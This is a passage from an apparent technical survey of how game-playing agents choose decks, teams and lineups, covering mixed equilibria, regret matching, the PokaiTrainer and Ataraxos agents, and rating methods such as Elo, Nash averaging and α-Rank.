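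The Hearthstone agent gives some support to this explanation. Without seeing any human games, it built a deck much like "Flamewaker Mage", a popular human deck from 2015 that relies on casting spells, whereas GAME's greedy script had led to decks with hardly any spells. Xiao and colleagues tested their agent against a player who had once ranked in the top ten in China, and the agent won both best-of-five series 3–0. The player could practise and build decks beforehand, but the simulator used an older version of the game than people were then playing. Six wins against one person show that the agent was strong, but not how it would do against a range of experts.

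Joint training was less successful at choosing a hero, the first decision in Hearthstone. When the researchers included this choice in the trajectory, the agent picked the same hero every time and played well only when both sides used the hunter. A stronger reward for random choices made it pick all three heroes equally often, which wasn't a useful preference either. The problem may be self-reinforcing, because an agent that stops choosing a hero also stops practising with it and becomes even less likely to choose it again. The researchers instead assigned heroes at random.

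They used randomness in deck building too. During training, each player had a 50% chance of starting with one, two or four random cards. This didn't change the win rate, but the finished decks looked more like human ones.

Bertram and colleagues acknowledge these results but doubt that joint training is practical yet for an unrestricted commercial game. Joint training needs a fast simulator, and the Hearthstone project covered only three heroes and a pool of about 350 cards. Version 1.5 of Legends of Code and Magic shows that an agent can handle new cards when a few attributes describe them fully. But a new Magic card may introduce a new rule, which a simulator has to include before an agent can practise with the card.

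### Pokémon teams

Pokémon team building resembles deck building, but each choice has far more settings. *VGC AI Competition* (Reis, Reis and Lau, 2021) treats it as a "meta-game" above the battles, in which players decide which creatures to bring and which moves to give them. In 2023, the same researchers and Novais proposed an adversarial approach to both automating team building and balancing this meta-game.

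Other team builders start from what people already use. *A Framework for Predicting the Impact of Game Balance Changes* (2024) generates teams for Pokémon Showdown, an online battle simulator, from the current metagame, the mix of teams in use at the time. It borrows from an earlier system that uses usage statistics to recommend additions to a team. As with human picks in Magic, a popular creature is not necessarily a strong one, but usage statistics also indicate which opponents a team is likely to meet.

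Researchers have searched for teams more directly in Pokémon GO, a simpler game with teams of three. Some look for teams that win regularly in a given metagame, and others look for a team that counters one particular opponent. The two goals can lead to different teams, as in the X, Y, Z game. *Pokémon GO Team Optimization* (2026) compares several classic search algorithms on the problem. A pool of about a thousand creatures gives roughly 170 million teams of three, which a computer can list, though testing each one in battle would take much longer.

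The official doubles format, with about 10¹³⁹ possible teams, is much harder. Two systems from 2026, VGC-Bench and PokaiTrainer, use existing teams instead of building their own. Angliss and colleagues describe team building as an open challenge. Training team building and play together would require a policy that could play almost any team well enough to test it fairly, and the Hearthstone agent had trouble keeping even three heroes in use.

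## How should an agent choose when both sides pick in secret?

A player who brings a ready-made Pokémon team still has to choose four of its six creatures at team preview, before learning which four the opponent has chosen. Unlike a drafting program, the player has no earlier picks to respond to. Suppose the players of the X, Y, Z game also choose in secret. Minimax over single lineups still selects Z, but an opponent who expects Z will play Y, and the cycle of best responses starts again. No single lineup is safe, so each player needs a mixed strategy.

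### The equilibrium of the X, Y, Z game

Let x, y and z be the probabilities with which a player uses X, Y and Z. The aim is to set them so that the opponent does equally well with every lineup and has no reason to prefer one. It is easiest to count how far each matchup lies from 50%. X is 30 points above even against Y, Y is 5 points above even against Z, and Z is 10 points above even against X. The opponent's average gain is therefore

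- 30y − 10z points with X,
- 5z − 30x points with Y,
- 10x − 5y points with Z.

All three are zero when y = 2x and z = 6x. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the player should use X one time in nine, Y two times in nine and Z six times in nine. We check this answer in the table, using the original win rates.

| Opponent's lineup | Calculation | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| X | (1 × 50 + 2 × 80 + 6 × 40) / 9 | 50% |
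| Y | (1 × 20 + 2 × 50 + 6 × 55) / 9 | 50% |
| Z | (1 × 60 + 2 × 45 + 6 × 50) / 9 | 50% |

*Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) verifies a mixed equilibrium in the same way, by showing that a player earns the same whichever strategy they switch to. It also states Nash's theorem, that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one mixed-strategy equilibrium. The much larger matrix at team preview therefore has one too.

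X does best against an opponent who picks at random, but players choose it least often at equilibrium. Its average is high because it wins 80% of the time against Y, which a sensible opponent rarely plays. Z doesn't beat any lineup that often, but no lineup beats it by more than 5 points.

The equilibrium mix wins exactly 50% against any opponent, even one who always plays Y. It is a good choice against an opponent who may adapt, but too cautious against one with a known weakness.

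An agent that chooses at random should usually choose some options more often than others. *The Team Order Problem* (2026) studies an exception. Two teams secretly decide the order in which their players will compete, and the team that wins most of the individual games wins the contest. If one team picks each possible order with equal probability, every pairing is equally likely whatever the other team does, so the other team can't gain by choosing one order over another. Choices between decks or creatures rarely have this symmetry.

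### A payoff matrix from real tournaments

*From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (Ramos and Soria, 2026) calculates an equilibrium for deck choice in the Pokémon card game. It uses results from tournaments held in January and February 2026 to fill a 14 by 14 matrix, with one row and one column for each common type of deck. The most popular deck, Dragapult Dusknoir, made up 15.5% of the field but won an estimated 46.7% of its games against the 14 types. The equilibrium gives it no weight and gives about 38% to Grimmsnarl Froslass, which made up 5.1% of the field.

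The calculation is exact, but it uses estimated win rates, some of them based on about a hundred games and with a margin of error of nine percentage points either way. Ramos and Soria therefore redrew every win rate within its margin of error and solved the game again, 10,000 times. Grimmsnarl's weight ranged from 0% to 48%, and only 2.1% of the repeats used the same set of decks as the original solution. Dragapult got no weight in 78% of the repeats. The data cast doubt on Dragapult but are far too limited to determine how often an agent should play each deck.

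The equilibrium may also be the wrong target at such a tournament. Many players there bring Dragapult, and a deck that does well against the decks people actually bring can be more useful than one chosen from the equilibrium. Ramos and Soria also note that their matrix covers only single matches and leaves out other reasons to choose a deck, such as its consistency over a long event.

### How a program finds the mix

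With three lineups, the equations take a few lines. For larger matrices, programs usually approach the equilibrium by playing the game repeatedly. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025) describes one common method, regret matching. After each round, a player calculates each option's regret, which is how much more that option would have earned than the mix the player actually used. The player adds up each option's regrets over all rounds, then plays each option in proportion to its total, ignoring options whose total is negative.

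Suppose both players of the X, Y, Z game do this, starting from equal probabilities.

| Round | X | Y | Z | Regret added for X, Y and Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | +6.7, −8.3, +1.7 |
| 2 | 80% | 0% | 20% | −2.0, −23.0, +8.0 |
| 3 | 33% | 0% | 67% | −6.7, −6.4, +3.3 |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 for Z, +5.0 for Y, −10.0 for X |

X looks best at first, so both players choose it, which makes Z attractive. By the fourth round they play only Z, and Y then gains 5 points of regret a round until they start to play it too. The current probabilities keep changing, but their average over all the rounds approaches 1/9, 2/9 and 6/9. If each player's average regret is at most ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching from their average strategy. The guaranteed bound on ε is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds cut it in half.

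DraftArtist's selection rule for drafts favours options with good average results and options it has rarely tried, but it lacks this guarantee when both sides move at once. In decoupled UCT, the version for simultaneous games, each player applies the rule separately to its own options. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) explains that both players can then keep selecting the same actions and circle the equilibrium without reaching it.

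### PokaiTrainer at team preview

PokaiTrainer uses counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which extends the idea of regret to games with hidden information and many decisions. It keeps separate regrets for each situation that a player can tell apart. At team preview both teams are public and neither player has chosen yet, so a single matrix is enough. As Yu describes it, the program goes through these steps:

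1. It fills the 8,100 cells of its 90 by 90 matrix, searching each battle within a fixed computing budget. Every turn is another matrix game, since both players move at once. Where the search stops, a value network estimates the result.
2. It runs 160 rounds of CFR on the finished matrix and gets a mix for each side.
3. It draws its own four creatures at random from its own mix.
4. It keeps the opponent's mix as a forecast of what the opponent has brought.

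The forecast matters because two of the opponent's four creatures start hidden in reserve. Once the starting pair appears, six pairs of reserves are possible. Suppose the opponent's mix starts A and B with C and D in reserve 12% of the time, with E and F 4% of the time, and never with any other pair. When A and B appear, the forecast becomes 75% for C and D and 25% for E and F. PokaiTrainer blends these figures with data on what people usually bring. During the battle, it drops possibilities that new evidence rules out and gives more weight to those under which the opponent's moves would be more likely.

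The program treats its own reserves differently. Its search assumes that the opponent already knows them, along with the hidden statistics of the program's creatures. The program therefore plays cautiously, as if against an opponent who knows more than a real one would, and its search never counts the possible benefit of surprising the opponent.

Yu checked how close the mixes come to equilibrium. At team preview, a best response within the program's own matrix would gain about 0.001 on the scale from −1 to +1, or roughly 0.05 percentage points of win probability. CFR therefore solves the matrix almost perfectly, but the matrix may be wrong. A value network from early in training overrated positions from the first two turns by an average of 0.28, or 14 percentage points, but those from the eighth turn on by only 0.01. Later training did not remove the error in the first turns. Team preview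 comes before the first turn, so it relies on the network's least accurate estimates. An equal error in all 8,100 cells would leave the mix unchanged, but uneven errors would make CFR accurately solve a game that differs from the real one.

### Testing the agent against an opponent who knows its mix

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, a test of exploitability that takes little compute. The tester knows the poker program's strategy and works out from it how likely the program is to hold each possible hand. It then picks the action that would earn the most if nobody bet again afterwards. Because it looks only one action ahead, its winnings, like an exploiter's, are only a lower bound on the program's true exploitability.

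The top three programs in the 2016 computer poker competition finished within 0.024 big blinds a hand of one another (the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets). Local best response won several big blinds a hand against the leading programs that Lisý and Bowling tested, more than the 0.75 a program would lose by folding every hand.

Yu ran a similar test on PokaiTrainer. His second version of the agent used decoupled UCT instead of CFR for every decision, with the same networks and ten times as many iterations. It won 51.7% of 2,048 games against the CFR version, which is about even. Against a simple search program that looks one turn ahead, it won 85.5% of games, compared with 78.5% for the CFR version. Based on these win rates alone, it would be reasonable to prefer decoupled UCT.

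The local best response had access to the four creatures the agent had brought and its probabilities for each action, but not to the action it drew. It played 256 games against each version in each of three modes. The agent always took its most likely action in the first mode, drew from probabilities sharpened to favour likely actions more strongly in the second, and drew from its original probabilities in the third. The table gives the local best response's win rate, so 50% means it found nothing to exploit.

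| How the agent picks its action | Against CFR | Against decoupled UCT |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most likely action | 77.7% | 74.6% |
| Sharpened mix | 52.3% | 72.7% |
| Full mix | 49.6% | 83.6% |

The two versions are even against each other but 34 percentage points apart when the opponent knows the full mix. However, Yu's decoupled UCT was still far from converging after its extra iterations, and its most-visited action usually had only about a fifth of the visits. Drawing from such a flat mix often produces a poor move. The comparison is therefore evidence against decoupled UCT with this amount of search, and a much longer search might narrow the gap.

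The first column shows that solving for the equilibrium is not enough if the agent then ignores the probabilities. The same problem appears in the X, Y, Z game, where an agent that always plays Z, the most likely lineup, loses 55% of games to Y. PokaiTrainer sharpens the mix by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1, which here gives X 2%, Y 10% and Z 88%. Y is again a best response and wins 53.7% of games against the sharpened mix, compared with 50% against the full mix. Z is a good lineup only while the opponent can't predict it. In a Pokémon battle the agent makes such a choice every turn, and the opponent's small gains add up to the 77.7% in the table.

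The 49.6% result has a margin of error of about six percentage points, and it is only a lower bound on what the best possible opponent could win. Such bounds can be very loose. Lisý and Bowling give the example of a poker player who always calls. A perfect opponent would win about 50 big blinds a hand from this player, but a local best response restricted to folding and calling wins nothing.

Yu's test also has limits. At team preview, the local best response plays as the agent itself would, so it never tries to exploit the agent's choice of four creatures. The only evidence for that choice is the calculation inside the program's own matrix. During battles, the local best response considers only the actions on the agent's shortlist and relies on the agent's estimates of positions. On 36% of the turns that Yu could check, human opponents' combined action for their two active creatures was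 not on the shortlist. An exploiter trained by reinforcement learning on whole games, including team preview, might find weaknesses that this test cannot.

### PokaiTrainer against people

The agent won 89 (59%) of the 150 best-of-three sets it played on Pokémon Showdown's public ladder, where its opponents did not know they faced a program. Their average rating was about 1320 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from differences in rating. The agent briefly reached 1492 and entered the top 500, but it kept falling back to the 1350–1400 range, which Yu reports as its strength. It was therefore stronger than its average opponent but well short of the best, who were rated as high as 1620.

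In half of the sets, the agent searched for longer, typically 23 seconds per decision instead of 2.7. In Yu's own tests, the agent had won 59.6% of its games with the longer search against a copy using the shorter one. Against people on the ladder, it won 45 of 75 sets with the longer search and 44 of 75 with the shorter one, so an advantage against a copy of the agent does not necessarily carry over to human opponents.

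Yu also looked for signs that opponents learned to beat the agent during a set. Including a third ladder run, the agent won 53% of first games, 51% of second games and 62% of third games. Its win rate did not decline overall, but three games give an opponent little time to work out the agent's mix. Two volunteers who challenged the agent privately played many more games, and after each one the program showed them the probabilities it had calculated. Against one, the agent won 27 of the first 36 games and 21 of the next 36. Against the other, it won 10 of the first 17 and 12 of the next 17. These results don't show whether the volunteers adapted.

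These results come from a single training run, so another run of the same method could produce a stronger or weaker agent. The games also used open team sheets, as official tournaments do, which show players every creature's moves, item and ability and hide only its exact statistics. With closed sheets, the agent would have to guess all of these, which Yu says his method can't yet do.

### Secret layouts in Stratego

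Stratego is a war game for two players, who each start with an identical set of 40 pieces. Each player secretly arranges their pieces on the four rows nearest them, and a piece's type stays hidden until it fights. Capturing the opponent's Flag wins the game. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, so no program can list them in a matrix as PokaiTrainer lists its 90 options.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained a separate network to produce layouts for their agent, Ataraxos. The network fills the squares one at a time. At each square it gives a probability for every type of piece, and the program draws one. Before a real game, the program draws a complete layout this way, without search, and flips it left to right half the time. The agent does search when choosing moves, using another network's estimate of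 where the opponent's pieces are.

The layout network learns from the results of games in which Ataraxos plays itself. Training makes a placement more likely when the following quantity is positive:

(o − v) + α(s − h).

Here o is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and v is the result the network predicted from the partly filled layout. In the second bracket, which rewards variety, s measures how improbable the rest of the layout was and h is the network's prediction of s. Without this bracket, the network could settle on one successful layout that opponents would learn to recognise.

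Setting the weight α is difficult, as it was for the Hearthstone agent's choice of hero. Ataraxos starts with a large α and reduces it during training. Sokota and colleagues found that reducing such rewards too quickly made the agent's choices predictable and often easy to exploit, while reducing them too slowly limited how well it played. This procedure makes stable progress in practice, but it does not give a measured distance from equilibrium, whereas CFR does on a 90 by 90 matrix.

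The finished network's layouts are hard to predict, but it favours some over others. It surrounds the Flag with Bombs about two-thirds of the time. Human players noticed that it puts valuable pieces near the front and the Flag in a back corner more often than people do, and that its layouts have less recognisable structure. In a smaller training run, the researchers replaced the learned layouts with uniformly random ones, and the agent improved much less. Random layouts are weak, and training with them also makes the playing policy worse at predicting its opponents' pieces.

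The main test of Ataraxos was a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. The games were spread over three weeks, and he knew that the agent would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and keep using it. The researchers paid him extra for each win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. It then won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees at the 2025 World Championship. DeepNash, an earlier Stratego agent, had won 19 of 28 at the 2023 championship. Its network also has a separate part for the layout, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

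Niemeijer had even more time to study the agent in Barrage, a variant with eight pieces a side. He first played 50 games against a version that chose its moves without search, winning 21, drawing 3 and losing 26. He then played 50 more against a version that used search and drew its layouts from the same network, winning 14, drawing 5 and losing 31. His worse result in the second series could be luck, and the search probably helped the agent. But if he had learned to anticipate its layouts, that was not enough to win him the second series.

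## Why is it hard to tell whether a lineup was a good choice?

Niemeijer's worse result in his second Barrage series may have been luck. Any judgement about a lineup is open to the same doubt, because a lineup's win rate also depends on chance and the players' skill.

### How many games a fair test takes

If a lineup's true chance of winning is near 50%, its win rate over n games will be within 1.96 × √(0.25/n) of that chance 95% of the time. A margin of three percentage points takes about 1,070 games. A fast simulator can play that many for one matchup, but the 11 million matchups in a pool of 18 heroes would take almost 12 billion games, and the 8,100 cells at team preview would take 8.6 million games for a single pair of Pokémon teams. Halving the margin takes four times as many games.

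In practice, researchers give each lineup far fewer games and keep the one that does best. Suppose they test 100 lineups for 100 games each, and every lineup has a true win rate of 50%. Luck typically shifts a result by about five points either way, and the best of the 100 results will be about 62%. In another 100 games, that lineup would probably fall back to about 50%. Researchers therefore can't use the same games both to pick a lineup and to measure how good it is.

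Lineups do differ in strength, so part of a high score is usually real. If true win rates varied about as much as luck does over 100 games, half of the apparent advantage would be real on average, so a lineup that won 62% of those games would have a true win rate of about 56%.

Similarly, a drafting program looks for the lineup with the highest predicted win rate, so it tends to find lineups that its win predictor overrates. Minimax limits this somewhat, because the simulated opponent's picks also tend to benefit from errors in its own favour. OpenAI Five's forecast of a 95% chance of winning came from such a search, so it was more likely to be too high than a forecast for a randomly chosen matchup.

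### Separating the lineup from the player

A win rate measures a lineup and its players together. In human records, players choose their own lineups, so collecting more games doesn't separate the two effects. Suppose lineup B's win rate would be two points higher than lineup A's for every player, but specialists mostly play A. Lineup A could still have the higher recorded win rate because its players are stronger.

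| | Specialists' win rate | Other players' win rate | Share of games played by specialists | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineup A | 60% | 45% | 80% | 57% |
| Lineup B | 62% | 47% | 20% | 50% |

A looks seven points better than B, but that figure is wrong, and a million more games would only make it more precise. *Identifying and Clustering Counter Relationships of Team Compositions in PvP Games* (Lin, Shih and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual win rates overlook differences in player skill. Comparing players of the same rank helps, but it also hides a strong deck's advantage, because a player with that deck climbs until the opponents are good enough to win about half the games.

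Having one trained agent play both sides removes the effect of which players choose which lineups. But the result then applies only to that agent, which may have practised some lineups more than others. Angliss and colleagues say that expert Pokémon players also struggle to play many different teams well.

Most lineups have no past results, so a predictor has to estimate their strength from other lineups. Lin and colleagues used 182,527 ranked games of League of Legends, a five-against-five hero game with 136 heroes in their data. The games contained 348,498 different lineups, less than 0.1% of the 360 million possible, and almost all of them appeared only once. A table of past results for each exact matchup identified the favourite correctly in 100% of the matchups it was built from and in none of the new ones, because it had no results for them. A neural network's accuracy fell from 78.9%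 on the matchups it was built from to 50.9% on new ones, little better than chance. The best result on new matchups, 53.6%, came from a simple model that adds up a separate strength for each hero.

The models may have learned something about lineups despite these low figures. Each matchup was played only once, so the test measures how well they predict the winner of a single game. If the better lineup typically wins 55% of the time, even a model that always picked the better lineup would be right only 55% of the time.

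### One rating per lineup

Chess players have long used the Elo system to combine results against different opponents, and researchers use it for agents and lineups too. Each player i has a rating R_i, and the predicted chance that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400)).

After a game, each rating changes by K(S − P), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, P is the predicted chance of winning, and K scales the change. The Bradley–Terry model is the same prediction formula written with strengths instead of ratings. If player i has rating R_i and strength s_i = 10^(R_i/400), then i beats j with probability s_i/(s_i + s_j).

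If every pair in the X, Y, Z game plays equally often, the best-fitting ratings are 1547 for X, 1512 for Z and 1441 for Y, with the average set at 1500.

| Matchup | True win rate of the first lineup | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 80% | 65% |
| X against Z | 40% | 55% |
| Y against Z | 55% | 40% |

Elo ranks X first and wrongly predicts that X beats Z. It also predicts the wrong favourite between Y and Z. These errors are not due to noise, since the ratings were fitted to the exact win rates. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that fitted Elo ratings reproduce each player's average win rate, but not necessarily its win rate against each opponent. X's predicted win rates average 60%, the same as its true ones.

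Elo can describe a set of win rates exactly if and only if, for any three players X, Y and Z, the odds of X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X multiply to 1. Here the product is 4 × 1.22 × 1.5, or about 7.3, so Elo cannot describe these win rates exactly.

Such loops occur among real agents. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and an older program called Zen. The version with a value network beat the version with a policy network in 70% of games, the policy version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings.

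A lineup's Elo rating also depends on which other lineups are in the pool. If two copies of Z join the X, Y, Z game, X's average win rate against the other lineups falls to 50%, Z's is 51%, and Z takes first place, even though no lineup has become better or worse. A developer who tests ten variants of one deck can therefore change the ranking of all the other decks.

### Adding a table of counters

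Lin and colleagues keep a single strength for each lineup and add a correction for counters, lineups that do unusually well against certain others. One network learns the strengths from match results. A second network sorts the lineups into M categories, and a table records how far each category's results against each other category differ from what the strengths predict. The predicted win rate of c1 against c2 is then

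s(c1) / (s(c1) + s(c2)) + T(k1, k2),

where s is a lineup's strength, k1 and k2 are the two categories and T is the entry in the table. For N lineups, a full payoff matrix has N² entries, whereas this model has N + M². With 1,140 lineups and nine categories, that is 1,221 numbers instead of about 1.3 million.

The researchers tested the model on an artificial game with 1,140 lineups and on records of real games. In the artificial game, a lineup is three different numbers from 1 to 20, and a higher total is better. Each lineup is also "rock", "paper" or "scissors", depending on the remainder when its total is divided by three, and the winning type gets a large bonus. The table below shows how often each model predicted the right favourite in games left out of training. The last column is for a network that predicts every matchup directly.

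| Game | Strength only | 3 categories | 9 categories | 27 categories | 81 categories | Every matchup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial game | 56.5% | 56.5% | 79.7% | 80.1% | 79.7% | 79.1% |
| Age of Empires II (45 civilisations) | 64.5% | 64.5% | 67.7% | 72.5% | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| Hearthstone (91 decks) | 81.2% | 81.3% | 85.2% | 91.3% | 94.8% | 95.4% |
| League of Legends | 51.1% | 51.1% | 50.9% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.9% |

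With 81 categories, the model almost matches direct prediction, but it hardly simplifies anything for the two middle games. Age of Empires II has only 45 civilisations, and in a case study the model put each one in its own category. Its table was then bigger than the payoff matrix it was meant to replace. The results for 27 categories are more informative. With that many, the model closes about 70% of the gap between the first and last columns, and for Hearthstone it needs only a tenth as many numbers as the full matrix. Three categories were too few even for the artificial game, which has exactly three types.

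Noise probably limits all the Age of Empires figures. The held-out data contain only about 250 games per pair of civilisations, which gives a margin of error of six percentage points, and many pairs have win rates closer to 50% than that. Even choosing the favourite by the exact win rates from the training games was right only 75.4% of the time.

In Hearthstone, the deck Treant Druid had the highest strength, 1.49, and appeared to dominate every other deck when the model used three categories. When it used nine, Aggro Paladin appeared as a counter. Aggro Paladin's strength was only 1.17, so the strengths alone would give Treant Druid a 56% chance of winning, but Aggro Paladin's category does well against Treant Druid's.

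The model learns from games played by whoever chose each deck, so it can't separate a deck's strength from the skill of its usual players. It can estimate the strength of a new lineup, but the League of Legends results show how poor those estimates can be. It also has to be retrained on a fixed set of games as the game changes. *Online Learning of Counter Categories and Ratings in PvP Games* (Lin and Wu, 2025) introduces Elo-RCC, which avoids this retraining by updating the ratings, the table and each lineup's estimated category after every game. With 81 categories, Elo-RCC reached 75.0% on Age of Empires II and 94.4% on Hearthstone, about the same as the networks. On the artificial game it reached only 65.3%, compared with the networks' 79.7%. It treats each lineup separately, so it can't use what it has learned about one lineup to judge another that shares two of its members.

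Balduzzi and colleagues had proposed a different extension of Elo, which gives each player two extra numbers to describe cycles. It predicted the right winner in all three Go pairings. It did badly in the tests by Lin and colleagues, scoring 51.0% on Age of Empires II and 61.1% on Hearthstone, but the step size, K, may be the cause. They ran both this method and ordinary Elo with K = 16, so a single game between equals moves each rating by eight points. A deck that wins 52% of its games against another should be rated only 14 points higher. When Lin and Wu reduced K to 0.1, ordinary Elo improved from 52.4% to 64.7% on Age of Empires II. They did not report trying the smaller K with the two-number method.

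### Rating lineups against an equilibrium

A better prediction of each matchup still doesn't say which lineup is best. Balduzzi and colleagues' answer is Nash averaging, which rates each lineup by its results against an equilibrium mix of the lineups in the table. The method has three steps:

1. Replace each win rate p with its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which is zero for an even matchup.
2. Find the Nash equilibrium of the resulting matrix. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
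3. Rate each lineup by its average log-odds against that mix.

For the X, Y, Z game, the mix is about 10% X, 20% Y and 70% Z, close to the equilibrium for win rates. All three lineups get a rating of zero, so none is better than the others. Adding two more copies of Z splits Z's 70% among the three copies and leaves the ratings unchanged. Weak lineups and near-duplicates therefore can't distort the result as they distort Elo. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) used the method to choose test opponents from ten trained teams. Only three received any weight, and their results against one another were intransitive.

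A rating of zero for all three lineups is correct but gives a player little help in choosing one. A small error in the data can also change the ratings abruptly. Suppose Z beats X in 51% of games instead of 60%. The mix then puts 85% of its weight on Z, and all three lineups still tie. If Z's win rate falls to 49%, X beats both of the others and gets all the weight, and Y drops from a tie for first to a rating equivalent to winning 20% of its games. Measuring this matchup to within one point, enough to tell 51% from 49%, takes about 9,600 games. Ramos and Soria's tournament data showed the same instability.

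*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) criticises Nash averaging for sometimes judging agents on only a few of the available tasks. Because the method ignores duplicates, users also have no way to give important tasks more weight. In a lineup evaluation, a deck that half the field plays therefore counts no more than one that hardly anyone brings. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that Nash averaging takes the choice of weights away from the user, and that its ratings are only as good as the data.

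Ranking by votes, the alternative that *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* develops, does not remove the cycle. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes how this works for Atari games. The agents are ranked by their scores in each game, and each ranking counts as one vote. If the three lineups in the X, Y, Z game are ranked in the same way by their win rates against each opposing lineup, X is ahead of Y, Y is ahead of Z, and Z is ahead of X, each by two votes to one.

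### Following the players who switch

*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) ranks lineups by how well they would last if players kept switching to better ones. It models a large population in which everyone plays the same lineup. Occasionally someone tries another, and if it does better, the whole population is likely to adopt it. The lineups on which the population would spend the most time in the long run rank highest.

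If selection is strong, a population in the X, Y, Z game adopts only lineups that beat its current one. It therefore switches from X to Z, then to Y, then back to X, and spends a third of its time on each. A lineup that lost to all three would soon disappear, so its share would be almost zero. α-Rank can thus separate lineups that recur from those that die out. But using the shares as a mixed strategy is not safe, because an opponent who always plays X beats an even mix of the three.

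α-Rank's main advantage is that it also works for games with many players or partly shared interests, where calculating a Nash equilibrium can be intractable. This matters less for two-sided games such as those discussed here, whose equilibria are easy to compute once the payoff matrix is known. The hard part is filling in the matrix, and α-Rank needs a filled matrix too. *α^α-Rank* (2019) tries to extend the calculation to larger numbers of strategies.

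Noise is also a problem, because under strong selection a matchup counts only as a win or a loss, whatever the margin. If the measured win rate of Z against X falls from 51% to 49%, X's share rises from a third to nearly all. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) finds that noise in match results strongly affects the rankings, and proposes playing more games in the matchups that matter most. In the X, Y, Z game, a few dozen games would show that X beats Y, while a close matchup might need thousands. In *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain*, Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek (2021) choose each next matchup by how much its result is expected to reveal about the final ranking.

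Newer work has mostly extended these methods to other kinds of games. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the first rating that ignores duplicates in games with any number of players, whose interests need not be strictly opposed. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) applies α-Rank to games that unfold over time. The results of both methods still depend on who played the games.

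### Do PokaiTrainer's top-rated teams beat people?

Yu tested whether ratings from an agent's own games carry over to games against people. He fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to 18,000 games in which PokaiTrainer played both sides, using 648 Pokémon teams that people had published. The median team played 48 games, so its win rate has a margin of error of 14 percentage points. Even if all 648 teams had been equally good, the one with the best record would have won about 72% of its games by chance.

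He then ran a tournament among 32 teams, nearly all of them the highest rated, with three games per pair and a longer search. The top two teams in the first ratings won only 45% and 43% of their games, and the winner, with 76%, had been ranked 11th of the 32. The first ratings still carried some information, since the two orderings of the 32 teams have a rank correlation of about 0.56, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means none.

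Some of the changes in rank may come from the longer search rather than luck. Two sturdy teams built around rain rose from 20th and 22nd to 5th and 8th, while an all-out attacking team fell from 8th to 21st. Yu suggests that sturdy teams give an agent with a deeper search more turns to outplay its opponent. When he split the original games by search budget, the results were consistent with this. So the best teams for the same networks seem to depend on how long they search.

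The tournament also included a team that had won a recent major event for human players. It finished last, winning 25% of its 93 games, too few wins for bad luck to explain. Yu thinks the team relies on surprising people, and that the agent neither finds those surprises nor falls for them. The person who won with it may also have been very good, since one tournament win doesn't show how much was due to the team and how much to the player.

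Yu's test against people consisted of 142 best-of-three sets on Pokémon Showdown's ladder. He drew the teams from the tournament's top eight and dropped two of them after 91 sets. His two earlier runs had used 16 teams picked for variety, with a median rank of 217 out of 648.

| Teams | Sets won | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-rated, shorter search | 44 of 75 (58.7%) | 95 of 179 (53.1%) |
| Mid-rated, longer search | 45 of 75 (60.0%) | 98 of 175 (56.0%) |
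| Top-rated, longer search | 80 of 142 (56.3%) | 172 of 327 (52.6%) |

The top-rated teams won three percentage points fewer sets than the mid-rated teams did in the two earlier runs combined, with a margin of error of about 11 points. They could be anywhere from eight points better to 14 points worse, which is too wide a range to firmly support Yu's conclusion that the stronger teams did not help. If they really were five points better, a test of this size would have had only about a one in seven chance of detecting it.

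Luck can change an agent's win rate a lot, even over dozens of sets. In this run, the agent won 52 of the first 81 sets (64%) but only 28 of the remaining 61 (46%). Yu checked the teams, the search and the opponents' ratings and found no cause other than chance. If he had stopped after 81 sets, the top-rated teams would have looked better than the mid-rated ones.

The experiment does provide evidence against a large benefit. In the tournament, where PokaiTrainer played both sides, the top eight teams won 67% of their games on average, or about 65% after a correction for the luck involved in finishing at the top. That is 15 points above an average team in a field of mostly highly rated ones. Against people on the ladder, their advantage over the mid-rated teams could be at most about six points, based on individual games, which give a more precise comparison than sets. Most of the tournament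 advantage therefore did not carry over to the ladder.

Reliably detecting a five-point difference would take about 1,500 sets with each group of teams, or about 7,000 games in all. Yu's agent played fewer than 2,000 ladder games throughout its development and evaluation.

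## What happens when the agent does not choose its own lineup?

Finding the better of two good lineups can take thousands of games, but a very bad lineup is easier to find. On 5 August 2018, after OpenAI Five had won two games with heroes from its own drafting program, OpenAI let the audience pick its heroes for a third. GosuGamers' *Bots decimate Humans in the OpenAI exhibition match* reports that spectators and viewers in the online chat chose a greedy, all-core lineup to put the agent at a disadvantage. Cores are heroes who need a lot of gold to become strong. A normal lineup also has supports, who need less gold and protect the cores early in the game, whereas five cores compete for the same gold.

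Before the game, OpenAI Five estimated its chance of winning at 2.9%. That estimate rose as high as 17%, but OpenAI Five lost after 35 minutes and 47 seconds.

### A bad lineup or bad play?

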